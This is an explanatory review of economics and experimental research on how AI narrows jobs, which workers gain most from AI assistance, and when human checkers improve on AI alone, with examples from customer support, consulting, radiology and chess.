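*How AI is narrowing jobs, not eliminating them* (2026) describes customer support as a weak bundle, meaning a job whose tasks are easy to separate. A company can send password problems to AI and angry customers to a person without the two having to coordinate. In *May Your Job Be Messy*, Coy gives nursing and store management as examples of jobs that mix work AI does well with social and physical work.

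An employer might be unable to split a job for several reasons. According to Briefly's *AI threatens jobs that can be 'unbundled'*, one person may have to carry liability for all the tasks, some tasks may make a worker better at others, or all the tasks may need the same background knowledge. Notes on the research from Princeton add that actions may need to be synchronised and that each task's results may be hard to measure separately. If nobody reads the magazine's article on rents, for example, the editor may not know whether the story or the writing was at fault. The notes also give radiology, where employers are still hiring, as an example of a strong bundle.

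Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* examines tasks that make a worker better at other tasks. A reporter who transcribes an interview may notice a contradiction that leads to the next question. Automating the transcription then saves little, because the reporter still does some of it to stay good at the rest of the job. Trammell shows that automating the first few tasks in such a group may add little or nothing to output, while automating the remaining ones adds more.

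These reasons for keeping a job whole could weaken. If an AI agent has read all the emails and files on a project, the person who knows the background is less special. Legislators can also change who is liable.

Telling a strong bundle from a weak one in advance is harder. If economists call a job a strong bundle only because no employer has split it yet, they haven't explained why its tasks stay together. One reasonable test is whether firms were already giving some of the job's tasks to assistants or contractors before AI arrived.

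### Why AI may take a step that people do better

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows why people can lose even tasks they do better than AI. It models work as a sequence of steps in which employers have a reason to avoid passing work back and forth between people and AI.

A small example shows how handovers between workers shape jobs. Each job costs the total skill it requires multiplied by the total time it takes. With free handovers, splitting three tasks among three specialists costs 9, while giving them all to one generalist costs 30, because the firm pays for all of the generalist's skills all of the time. When handovers take time, three specialists cost 18.5, and the cheapest arrangement, which gives the first two tasks to one person, costs 18.

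AI allows another arrangement, which Demirer and colleagues call a chain. AI does several consecutive steps and a person checks only the last one. If anything went wrong along the way, the AI tries again. The expected human time is:

T = t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Here t is the time a person needs to prompt the AI and check one attempt, and each q is the chance that the AI gets one step right.

Demirer and colleagues use the example of a data scientist who fetches data, builds an analysis and drafts a report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that prompting for a report and checking it takes 30 minutes, and that the AI gets the analysis and the report each right 90% of the time. The expected human time for those two steps is 30 / (0.9 × 0.9), or 37 minutes. The data scientist can fetch the data by hand in 6 minutes. Having AI fetch it as a separate step, with its own check, would take over 8 minutes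 on average, so the person is better at this step.

But suppose AI fetches the right data 95% of the time. Adding that step to the chain raises the expected time from 37 minutes to 39, whereas doing it by hand would add 6 minutes, so it makes sense to give the AI that step. The data scientist would keep it only if the AI's success rate were below about 86%.

Chains could make expertise less valuable. In the model, the person who oversees a chain needs only the skill to manage its last step, and workers are paid nothing for the skills behind the earlier steps. A firm that used to employ several specialists might hire one less skilled person to run the chain. Small improvements in AI may change little until a longer chain becomes worthwhile, and then the firm may reorganise the work all at once.

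The most doubtful assumption is that checking the final output takes the same effort however many steps came before it. This may be reasonable for a program that either runs or doesn't, but it is much less so for research. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment for Epoch AI went wrong at an early setting, and someone who checks only the last step has to know a lot about the earlier ones to catch a mistake like that.

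Demirer and colleagues have some evidence that AI use follows this pattern. They combined exposure scores with records of how people use Claude, and had a GPT model put each occupation's tasks in order. The steps done by AI tended to be next to each other. Among occupations with the same share of exposed steps, AI did less where those steps were scattered. This may explain why AI helps more with preparing a lecture than with tutoring, where preparation is mixed in with responding to the student.

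The steps AI does might cluster together simply because neighbouring steps are similar, and not because AI does them as a chain. Demirer and colleagues partly address this by comparing similar steps in different occupations, and they found that AI was more likely to do a step where it also did the neighbouring ones. But the order of the steps came from a language model rather than from watching people work, so these results are suggestive at best.

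### How one job can survive at another's expense

A job that an employer cannot split may still take over work from the job below it. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, assumes that a job's wage depends on its most expert task. Giving easy tasks to an expert wastes expensive time, but someone else would have to reconstruct what has already been done. Employers draw the boundaries between jobs where these two losses balance.

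The effect of automation depends partly on who can operate the machine. If it has a standard interface, an employer can move the automated task out of the job and split up the remaining tasks. If operating it requires detailed knowledge of the work being done, the person with that knowledge may take on more tasks. AI can also change job boundaries without automating anything, by making it easier for one worker to continue what another started.

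Suppose a junior researcher at the magazine gathers rent figures for a senior editor. Once AI can gather them, the editor can ask it for them directly, since the editor knows what the story needs. The researcher's job is gone, but the editor's pay need not change much because the hardest part of the editor's job is still deciding what to publish. Gans shows that the same protection that preserves a top job can eliminate a less expert one in this way, a loss that a count of editors alone would miss.

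Employers also choose how to redesign a job. Gans describes a hospital where AI begins to read images. The hospital could give radiologists a broader role that combines talking to other doctors with overseeing the AI, or it could hire separate specialists to oversee it. A skill that previously earned no extra pay could become the main skill the hospital pays for.

### How to tell the models apart

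These models can give different answers for the same job, but each has assumptions that researchers can check.

| Model | Main assumptions | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autor and Thompson | Expertise is a ladder, and workers must do every task that machines don't | Pay rises after an occupation loses its hardest tasks and gains no new ones |
| Gans and Goldfarb | Task qualities multiply, and more time improves the work | Workers with fewer tasks do the remaining ones no better |
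| Garicano and colleagues | Some tasks cost too much to separate | Employers remove people from jobs rated in advance as hard to split just as often as from other jobs |
| Demirer and colleagues | One check at the end is enough, and takes no longer for a longer chain | Each extra hidden step adds as much checking as it saves |
| Gans | A job's pay follows its hardest task, and passing work on is costly | Pay changes a lot while the job's hardest task, and the going rate for it, stay the same |

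Autor and Thompson have the most evidence, but it comes from four decades in which computers mostly followed explicit rules. Demirer and colleagues have data on current AI, but the data show who does each step, not what happens to pay. Gans and Goldfarb, and Garicano and colleagues, use models to make plausible claims about individual jobs, but testing those claims would require records of how workers spend their time before and after AI arrives, and of how good their work is.

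Payroll data alone may mislead about how AI affects pay. If a hospital makes its radiologists responsible for overseeing AI, their pay may rise because of the new duties, but a study that treats the job as unchanged would attribute the rise to AI reading scans. Gans shows that such a study can even get the direction of AI's effect wrong.

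## Does AI help beginners or experts more?

In most experiments so far, AI has improved beginners' performance more than experts', because it gives beginners answers that experts already know. Experts tend to gain more when users have to decide which problem to work on or which of the AI's suggestions to ignore. When AI narrows the gap between beginners and experts at a task, the experts' skill becomes less scarce and may earn a smaller premium.

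### Trials in which beginners gained most

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 30 to 34% more, while the rate for the most experienced agents barely changed. According to *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026), the assistant had learned from successful agents' conversations, so novices could pick up their methods from it. The paper also describes an online sales trial in which inexperienced agents gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced ones.

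The pattern was similar for writing. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks suited to their occupations and let half of them use ChatGPT. ChatGPT cut the average time by 40% and raised quality by 18%, and weaker writers gained more than stronger ones.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 tasks, such as dividing up the market and drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their answers about 32% higher. Consultants in the bottom half on an earlier warm-up task improved by 31% and those in the top half by 11%, according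 to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). Accounts based on the 2023 working paper give 43% and 17%.

Both pairs of figures probably overstate how much AI closed the gap, because they compare each half's scores with AI to its own warm-up scores without it. Some consultants in the bottom half had just done unusually badly on the warm-up and would have improved even without AI. The warm-up was a weak guide to ability, since a consultant who scored one point higher on it scored only about 0.17 points higher on the main task.

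### When users had to judge the advice

The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete, but notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer.

Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who also took a short course in how to prompt it. Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI users' recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong. A manager who judged these consultants by how well they argued would have had trouble spotting the mistake. On average, AI misled professionals within their own field, but these averages cannot show whether it misled the weaker ones more.

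A study of small businesses in Kenya offers evidence that judgement can widen the gap. Otis and colleagues gave entrepreneurs an AI business mentor and found no significant effect on average revenue or profit, but those who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost. As Dang and Nguyen recount, both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but chose different parts of it to act on. Advice to cut prices, for example, could bring one shop new customers but wipe out another's profit.

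In a university debating competition, AI helped the stronger debaters more overall. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, report that it helped weaker debaters argue more clearly and stronger ones with credibility, rhetoric and refuting their opponents.

### What newer trials found

Most early trials compared people within one occupation, who had already passed the same hiring process. In late 2025, Cruces and colleagues instead recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina with different levels of education. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss, studied several sources of information and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. Some had an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

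Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher, a moderate gap. With AI, both groups did much better and the gap fell to 0.139, about a quarter as large. Based on the chat logs, the remaining gap may be partly because more educated participants wrote more detailed prompts and organised their work with the assistant somewhat better. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about the problem without AI. Those who had used it did no worse than the others, but there was still a gap of 0.200 between the education groups.

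A trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba shows that AI can leave the best workers worse off. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 customer-service agents for four weeks in early 2024. An AI assistant suggested a diagnosis of each customer's problem and a solution, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Access to the assistant helped agents identify problems 7.9% faster and raised customer ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. It did not change how often customers came back within three days with the same problem.

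Agents with the lowest ratings before the trial gained the most from AI. Those in the top fifth received worse ratings with it, and more of their customers came back. Agents often handled two or three chats at once, and top performers who used AI spent longer away from each one, so AI may have disrupted a routine that already worked. All the agents had less than a year's experience, so even the top performers were newcomers. But METR found in 2025 that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI on code they knew well.

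Results from law are similar but more limited. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe an experiment with law school exams in which the weakest students improved enormously with AI and the strongest did worse. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a newer study in which OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and a legal research tool, Vincent AI, each improved the quality of most kinds of legal work tested, but these average improvements don't show who gained most.

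In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 students, mostly engineers, to teach themselves how language models work over three days. Those who studied with ChatGPT scored 56% on the final test, compared with 48% for those who used other resources. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained most from AI, but skill at prompting it and checking its answers did. This last finding is less certain because the paper first lists that skill among the things students rated themselves on, then later describes it as inferred from their behaviour. Among beginners using ChatGPT, those who received a map of the topics to study did somewhat better than the others, and their scores varied less.

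Dang and Nguyen studied a British university economics course in which students received AI-generated podcasts and study guides, checked and corrected by a teaching assistant, for half the syllabus. Students scored 2.34 points out of 50 higher on that half than their marks on the other half and the previous year's results would predict. About three-quarters of the gain came from the bottom fifth of marks. However, the average gain was no longer robust when they left out the previous year's lowest scorers. Students may also have moved revision time towards the topics with new materials.

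### A rule, and where it fails

The gap between beginners and experts should narrow when AI supplies a usable answer, and widen when the user has to choose the problem or reject bad output. Dang and Nguyen make a similar argument. They call the expertise needed to tell good AI output from bad the "judgement burden", and argue that it falls hardest on people who know least.

| Trial | What the user had to do | Predicted gap | Actual gap |
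| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer support (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Use or adapt a suggested reply | Narrower | Narrower |
| Professional writing (Noy and Zhang) | Prompt for a draft and edit it | Narrower | Narrower |
| Kenyan entrepreneurs (Otis and colleagues) | Choose which advice to follow | Wider | Wider |
| University debating | Choose and defend arguments | Wider | Wider overall, narrower in clarity |
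| Business problem in Argentina (Cruces and colleagues) | Combine AI's suggestions into a reply | Narrower | Narrower |
| Alibaba (Ni and colleagues) | Send, edit or ignore a suggestion | Narrower | Narrower, partly because the best agents got worse |
| Learning with ChatGPT (Anand and Idan) | Choose questions and check answers | Wider | No clear change by grades or prior knowledge |
| Checked study materials (Dang and Nguyen) | Study them | Narrower | Narrower |

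The rule fits most of these results, but some are weak tests of it. In the economics course, no group received unchecked AI materials or new materials written by a person. Extra podcasts might have helped struggling students no matter who made or checked them.

Anand and Idan's results contradict the rule more clearly. Their students had to choose their own questions and judge the answers, so those who already knew more should have gained more. The rule could still hold if the relevant expertise was in using AI, since beginners who were good at using it benefited especially. But prompting skill alone doesn't protect people from mistakes, because the consultants who took the prompting course were no better at rejecting GPT-4's wrong answer, and were probably worse.

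The Alibaba result also has a cause that the rule doesn't cover. The rule can explain why top agents would gain little from a suggestion they could have written themselves, but not why they would do worse.

The rule is also limited in software development. Cruces and colleagues cite field experiments with 4,867 developers where the less experienced gained more from AI, and a study of over 160,000 developers where the gains went mainly to experienced ones. "Coding" can mean completing a function or deciding how a system should work, so the rule predicts little unless we know what the developers were doing.

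The rule also depends on how reliable AI is at the time. The brand task was hard for consultants using GPT-4 because they had to notice that its answer was wrong. If a newer model reads the interviews correctly, it can supply the right answer, and weaker consultants may gain the most.

### Doing the work and knowing where to apply it

Agrawal and colleagues distinguish the skill of carrying out work, which they call implementation skill, from two kinds of judgement. Opportunity judgement is the ability to notice something worth doing or improving, and payoff judgement is knowing what to do with a result, as when a doctor chooses a treatment after a diagnosis.

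Writing clear sentences and plotting the chart for the magazine's article on rents take implementation skill. An editor uses opportunity judgement to notice that rents would make a good story, and payoff judgement to recognise which draft works. In the model, AI substitutes for implementation skill and always complements opportunity judgement. It usually complements payoff judgement too, unless people using AI reduce their own effort so much that they succeed less often.

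A simplified version of their formula for the value of a worker's output, after subtracting the cost of effort, is:

V = Γ × (b × s + θ / s)

Here, s is implementation skill and θ is the quality of the AI tool. Γ rises with how often the worker spots something worth doing, and b combines payoff judgement with the size of each possible improvement. The tool adds θ/s, which is larger for less skilled workers because the same help saves them more effort.

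Suppose b is 16 for everyone and a new tool has a quality of 3. With these invented numbers, four workers would produce:

| Worker | s | Γ | Value without AI | Value with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less skilled, spots few opportunities | 0.5 | 1 | 8 | 14 |
| Skilled, spots few opportunities | 1 | 1 | 16 | 19 |
| Less skilled, spots many opportunities | 0.5 | 2 | 16 | 28 |
| Skilled, spots many opportunities | 1 | 2 | 32 | 38 |

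Among workers who spot few opportunities, AI reduces the advantage of being skilled from 8 to 5. Among skilled workers, it increases the advantage of spotting more opportunities from 16 to 19. Before AI, a skilled worker who spotted few opportunities was worth the same as a less skilled worker who spotted more. With AI, the less skilled worker is worth almost 50% more than the skilled one.

Agrawal and colleagues show that inequality can therefore fall at first and rise later as tools improve, provided workers initially differ enough in implementation skill. On this account, the early trials covered only the first stage. That is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Of the experiments they cite, only the debating competition comes close to separating skill from judgement, and only if clarity counts as skill and refutation as judgement.

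The model also treats skill and judgement as unrelated, whereas many people acquire judgement by doing the work. And it assumes that only people exercise judgement. If AI becomes good at spotting opportunities, people who are good at spotting them will lose some of their advantage.

### How much of the work people hand over

Whether AI supplies the whole answer depends partly on how people use it. In Anthropic's usage records, people tend to write articles with a chatbot but delegate the whole task to an AI agent. In the Alibaba trial, customer service workers used the AI assistant's suggestions in about 22% of chats, and sent them unchanged about three times as often as they edited them. Over the four weeks, sending them unchanged became more common, but editing did not.

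About 18% of agents with access never used a suggestion, and about 6% used one in every chat. Newer and lower-rated agents used suggestions more, which may partly explain why they gained more.

People can do well by handing most of a well-defined task to AI. In the Argentine trial, participants who relied heavily on AI did well on the main task even if they put in little effort themselves. With an agent, the user mostly chooses the task and judges the result. Experts should be better at both, but a reliable agent would also let beginners complete work they could not have done before. These trials tested chat assistants, suggested replies and ready-made study materials, so they do not show which effect is larger with agents.

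### Why a narrower gap may not mean more equal pay

Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that the experiments showing a levelling effect give everyone the same task, but workers in the economy do different things. Even if AI narrows the gap between junior and senior support agents, it may still help lawyers more than cleaners.

People also differ in whether they use AI at all. Experiments remove this difference by giving everyone in one group access to AI and a reason to use it. In *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, Imas argues that many workplaces do not provide both, and that training and encouragement from managers could help.

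In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) use a model of the labour market to estimate how much this could matter. In their middle scenario for AI progress, the ratio of high to low wages falls by 24% and average wages rise by 28%. When they include the cost of adopting AI, which is highest for less skilled workers, the ratio still falls by 15% but average wages rise by only 0.3%.

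The wage gap narrows in their model mainly because AI makes tasks easier, so more people can do jobs that used to require more skill. Many of the occupations that gain the most workers also see the largest falls in relative pay. Autor and Thompson found the same effect when computers took over the harder part of inventory clerks' work.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) reaches a different conclusion by modelling AI that can do a worker's job by itself. In the model, the most knowledgeable people always gain because they can direct cheap AI workers instead of human ones. The least knowledgeable gain only if AI is advanced enough to give them better or cheaper expert help. This model is closer to how people use AI agents, but it assumes that computing power stays scarce relative to the work available.

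### Which skills AI replaces and which it rewards

The evidence is strongest for skills that AI can replace on well-defined tasks, and weaker for the skills it makes more valuable.

| Skill | Effect of AI on its value | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting routine professional text | Lower | Strong: Noy and Zhang's trial, supported by the consultants' writing tasks |
| Diagnosing common customer problems and replying | Lower | Strong: large field studies at two companies |
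| Solving a self-contained business problem | Lower where AI is reliable | Moderate: Cruces and colleagues, but the consultants' brand task shows the limit |
| Noticing that a persuasive answer is wrong | Higher while AI still makes such mistakes | Moderate: AI clearly misled consultants, but the averages do not show who resisted it best |
| Choosing which advice to act on | Higher | Moderate: one field experiment in Kenya |
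| Prompting AI and checking its answers | Probably higher | Weak: one student trial with an unclear measure, and prompt training did not help on the brand task |
| Spotting opportunities worth pursuing | Higher | Weak: mainly the theory of Agrawal and colleagues |
| Verbal skill in general | Lower, and more so than manual or mathematical skill | Weak: Althoff and Reichardt's simulation |

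## Does a human checker improve on AI working alone?

People who can spot AI's mistakes should become more valuable, but a person who checks AI's answers may also overrule correct ones. In experiments so far, people working with AI have on average done better than people working alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Checkers help most when they have knowledge the AI lacks and can tell which of its answers to distrust.

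### Beating the person is easier than beating the AI

Human–AI synergy means that a person and an AI working together do better than either does alone. Many studies can't detect it because they only compare people who have AI with people who don't. That comparison may be enough where the law requires a person anyway, but it doesn't show that the person improves on AI working alone.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) describe an experiment in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI helped them but would have done better without them. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone.

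Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations so that they could compare tasks with different scoring systems. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large difference. The table shows how people with AI compared with either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

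| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
| --- | --- |
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions, such as choosing a diagnosis from a list | −0.27 |
| Creation, such as writing text | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| Tasks where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 |
| Tasks where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |

In more than 95% of these set-ups, the person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it, which would make AI hardest to check on the tasks it does best.

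They also suggest a possible reason for the better results in creation tasks. A person can supply the idea for an image while AI fills in the details, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers. But only 34 of the results came from creation tasks.

Most of these studies used older AI that classified things or made predictions. An October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covered generative AI, which produces text and images. The researchers had AI agents find and read the studies, and 420 papers qualified. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying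 experiments. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so the agents may have misread some papers.

Comparing the pair with whichever of the two does better alone is slightly unfair to the pair for two reasons, though neither explains a loss as large as 0.54. When two scores both contain some luck, the higher one has probably had more of it, which makes it a little too high a standard. An employer also may not know in advance whether the person or the AI will do better.

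### Doctors with AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues hired 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists read some X-rays with no other information and others with the patient's clinical history, an AI's estimates of how likely each abnormality was, or both. The AI was trained on about 250,000 X-rays but had no access to the histories. Five experienced chest specialists provided the standard for judging accuracy.

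The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own closer to the AI's, but they were no more accurate on average and took about 4% longer. Their accuracy improved when the AI predicted with confidence that an abnormality was absent, and fell when its prediction was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

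A trial with a language model had a similar result. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The doctors listed possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and what to do next. Graders didn't know which doctors had GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

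Some of that gap may come from prompting, because the researchers wrote a careful prompt for GPT-4 while the doctors had to write their own. Clinicians had also summarized each patient's case beforehand, so GPT-4 never had to take a history or examine anyone.

Doctors have benefited from AI on other tasks. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 doctors, those with GPT-4 scored higher on open-ended questions about managing patients. But reviews of the clinical evidence have mostly found that synergy is uncommon. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* analysed 52 studies and found that AI could improve clinicians' performance but the pair rarely achieved full synergy. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with a language model did not always beat the model alone.

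Results from live screening are more encouraging. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the usual two readers. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common, which suggests that the lighter workload did not lead to more missed cancers. In a trial of 685 colonoscopies, doctors found growths in 54.8% of patients when AI highlighted possible ones, compared with 40.4% without it.

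These trials show that doctors using AI can do better than doctors working in the usual way. But the mammography trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it cannot show how much the human readers contributed. AI already screens for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reviewing its decisions. In a trial of 900 people, one such system detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of healthy patients.

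Sánchez suggests that AI helped more in screening than in diagnosis because its output was easier to check. A doctor can look again at a highlighted spot, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This explanation fits the results, but no trial has tested it directly.

### How people lose the benefit of good advice

The radiologists paid too little attention to the AI. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own evidence 0.88, where 1 would be full weight. This mistake alone would not have made them worse than they were without AI, because they would still have moved in the right direction, though not far enough.

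Double-counting evidence can do more damage. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how valuable independent evidence is, using the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is only 6.5%. If both do, and their errors are unrelated, it is 83%.

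If the doctor and the AI always make the same mistakes, because both are looking at the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who believes it is 83% has counted the same evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists treated the AI's estimates as independent of their own in roughly this way, which explains how accurate advice could make some of their readings worse.

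People also accept bad advice, a tendency known as automation bias. In one experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. A real system would be wrong far less often, so the experiment shows that experts can be misled, but not how often they are in practice.

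AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service detected 71% of a set of cancers on their own, but only 39% when they used an AI that had missed those cancers. A reader who expects the AI to flag anything suspicious may look less carefully at the rest of the image.

People both neglect AI and trust it too much, perhaps because they cannot tell its good advice from its bad. They may then give all of it a moderate weight, which is too little when it is right and too much when it is wrong. The same can happen with human advice, since doctors in another experiment did about equally badly whether they were told that wrong advice came from AI or from a human expert. Training may not be enough to fix this. Forty-four doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them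 wrong advice, though the trial had no untrained doctors to compare them with.

Some evidence suggests that doctors in real clinics do not simply copy AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which doctors' notes from chatbot-assisted consultations were statistically indistinguishable from notes written without the chatbot. This is reassuring about routine use, but it does not show that the doctors would have caught a serious error.

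People who check an AI's output one case at a time cannot see some of its failures. Hundreds of US hospitals used a commercial model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Researchers who examined 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor who sees a few alerts a week has little chance of detecting these error rates.

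### When a pair can beat both

Amin and colleagues work out how good an AI has to be before double-counting makes the pair worse than the AI alone. In their model, a person estimates an unknown quantity using some evidence of their own and a recommendation from an AI. The person knows how reliable each source is, but wrongly treats them as independent. The expected errors, measured as the average squared distance from the truth, are:

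Person alone: 1 / (p + h)

AI alone: 1 / (p + a)

Person with AI: 1 / (p + h + a) + 2λa / (p + h + a)²

Here h is the strength of the person's evidence, a is the strength of the AI's, and p is the strength of what was known beforehand. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If nothing overlaps, the last term is zero and the person combines the evidence perfectly.

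Suppose p and h are both 1 and the overlap is 67%. The last column shows how well a person would do if they knew about the overlap and allowed for it.

| Strength of AI | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Best of these three | Person who allows for overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.510 | Person alone | 0.487 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | Person with AI | 0.462 |
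| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.463 | AI alone | 0.427 |

Working with the weakest AI makes the person slightly less accurate. With the middle one, the two together are more accurate than either alone, even though the AI is less accurate than the person. The strongest AI still makes the person more accurate, but adding the person no longer improves on the AI alone.

A person and an AI work better together than either does alone only if the AI becomes good enough to help before it becomes good enough to replace the person. With 45% overlap, the pair is best at any AI strength up to 1.55. With 67% overlap, it is best only when the AI's strength is between 0.68 and 1.10. With 85% overlap, the pair is never best, and the employer should switch from the person to the AI once the AI is stronger.

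Amin and colleagues conclude that AI alone will eventually outperform AI with a human checker if the AI keeps improving and people keep using it in the same way. People who allowed for the overlap would always add something, but possibly not much. In the last row of the table, even a perfect checker would reduce the AI's error only from 0.435 to 0.427, which may not justify paying someone to check.

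The model assumes that the overlap stays about the same as AI improves, because AI keeps drawing on the same information. But the overlap could shrink if a new sensor gave AI evidence that no doctor has, or grow if a hospital gave its AI the clinical histories that were part of the radiologists' advantage, leaving the radiologists with less to add.

### Did chess show where this ends?

The IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later, Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a program. In 2005, two American amateurs won an online tournament open to any combination of people and computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had programs. Kasparov attributed their success to their skill in guiding their computers. But programs eventually did better without a human partner.

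In chess, it was hard for people to keep an advantage over programs. The program has the full position, so the person can't add information it lacks, as a doctor sometimes can with a patient's history. Chess also has fixed rules and clear results, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from each game.

In much professional work, people may remain useful partners to AI for much longer than they did in chess. A magazine editor, for example, may know things about a city that nobody has written down. It can also be less clear than in chess whether an answer is right. In the radiology experiment, the "right" answer was the combined opinion of five specialists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

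However, chess players also used clear results to find out that the human partner had stopped helping. A hospital or magazine that never measures how well its AI does alone could keep a checker for years without noticing that the checker makes the work worse.

### Designs that do better

The alternative to checking everything is to send only some cases to people. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate the best way to divide X-rays between the AI and radiologists, based on the AI's estimates. The AI would decide the cases where it was reliable enough, and radiologists would read most of the others without seeing its estimate. For one common type of abnormality, people would be involved in only about half the cases, even if a missed diagnosis were extremely harmful. Compared with having a radiologist read every X-ray, this would reduce errors and save about $4.90 of the $10 cost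 of each reading.

The study did not test this arrangement in a hospital, and it might work less well in practice. Radiologists who know that the AI has already removed the easy cases may read the rest differently. Whether hospitals would then employ fewer radiologists also depends on demand and on the other parts of the job.

Another option is to give people and AI different parts of the same task. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments that divided the work this way, although those experiments may have differed in other respects. At the magazine, AI could compare every figure in the rent chart with the source data while a person phones the tenants to confirm their quotations, so neither would have to judge the other's work.

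Employers can also combine independent answers from people and AI. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, researchers analysed over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different mistakes. Groups with several people and several models did best, but they would be expensive to use for routine cases.

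Conversation with an AI may work better than one-way advice from it. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People scored 55.5% alone, while GPT-4o scored 71% and a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 39%. Talking with GPT-4o raised people's scores by an estimated 24 percentage points, enough to beat GPT-4o alone. Even talking with Llama raised them by 16 points. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers.

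In a second dataset, 1,621 people took part in similar experiments in which the AI gave a recommendation and an explanation but could not discuss them. People with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. The tasks differed between the two datasets, so conversation may not account for the whole difference in results. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a person may add less to a current one.

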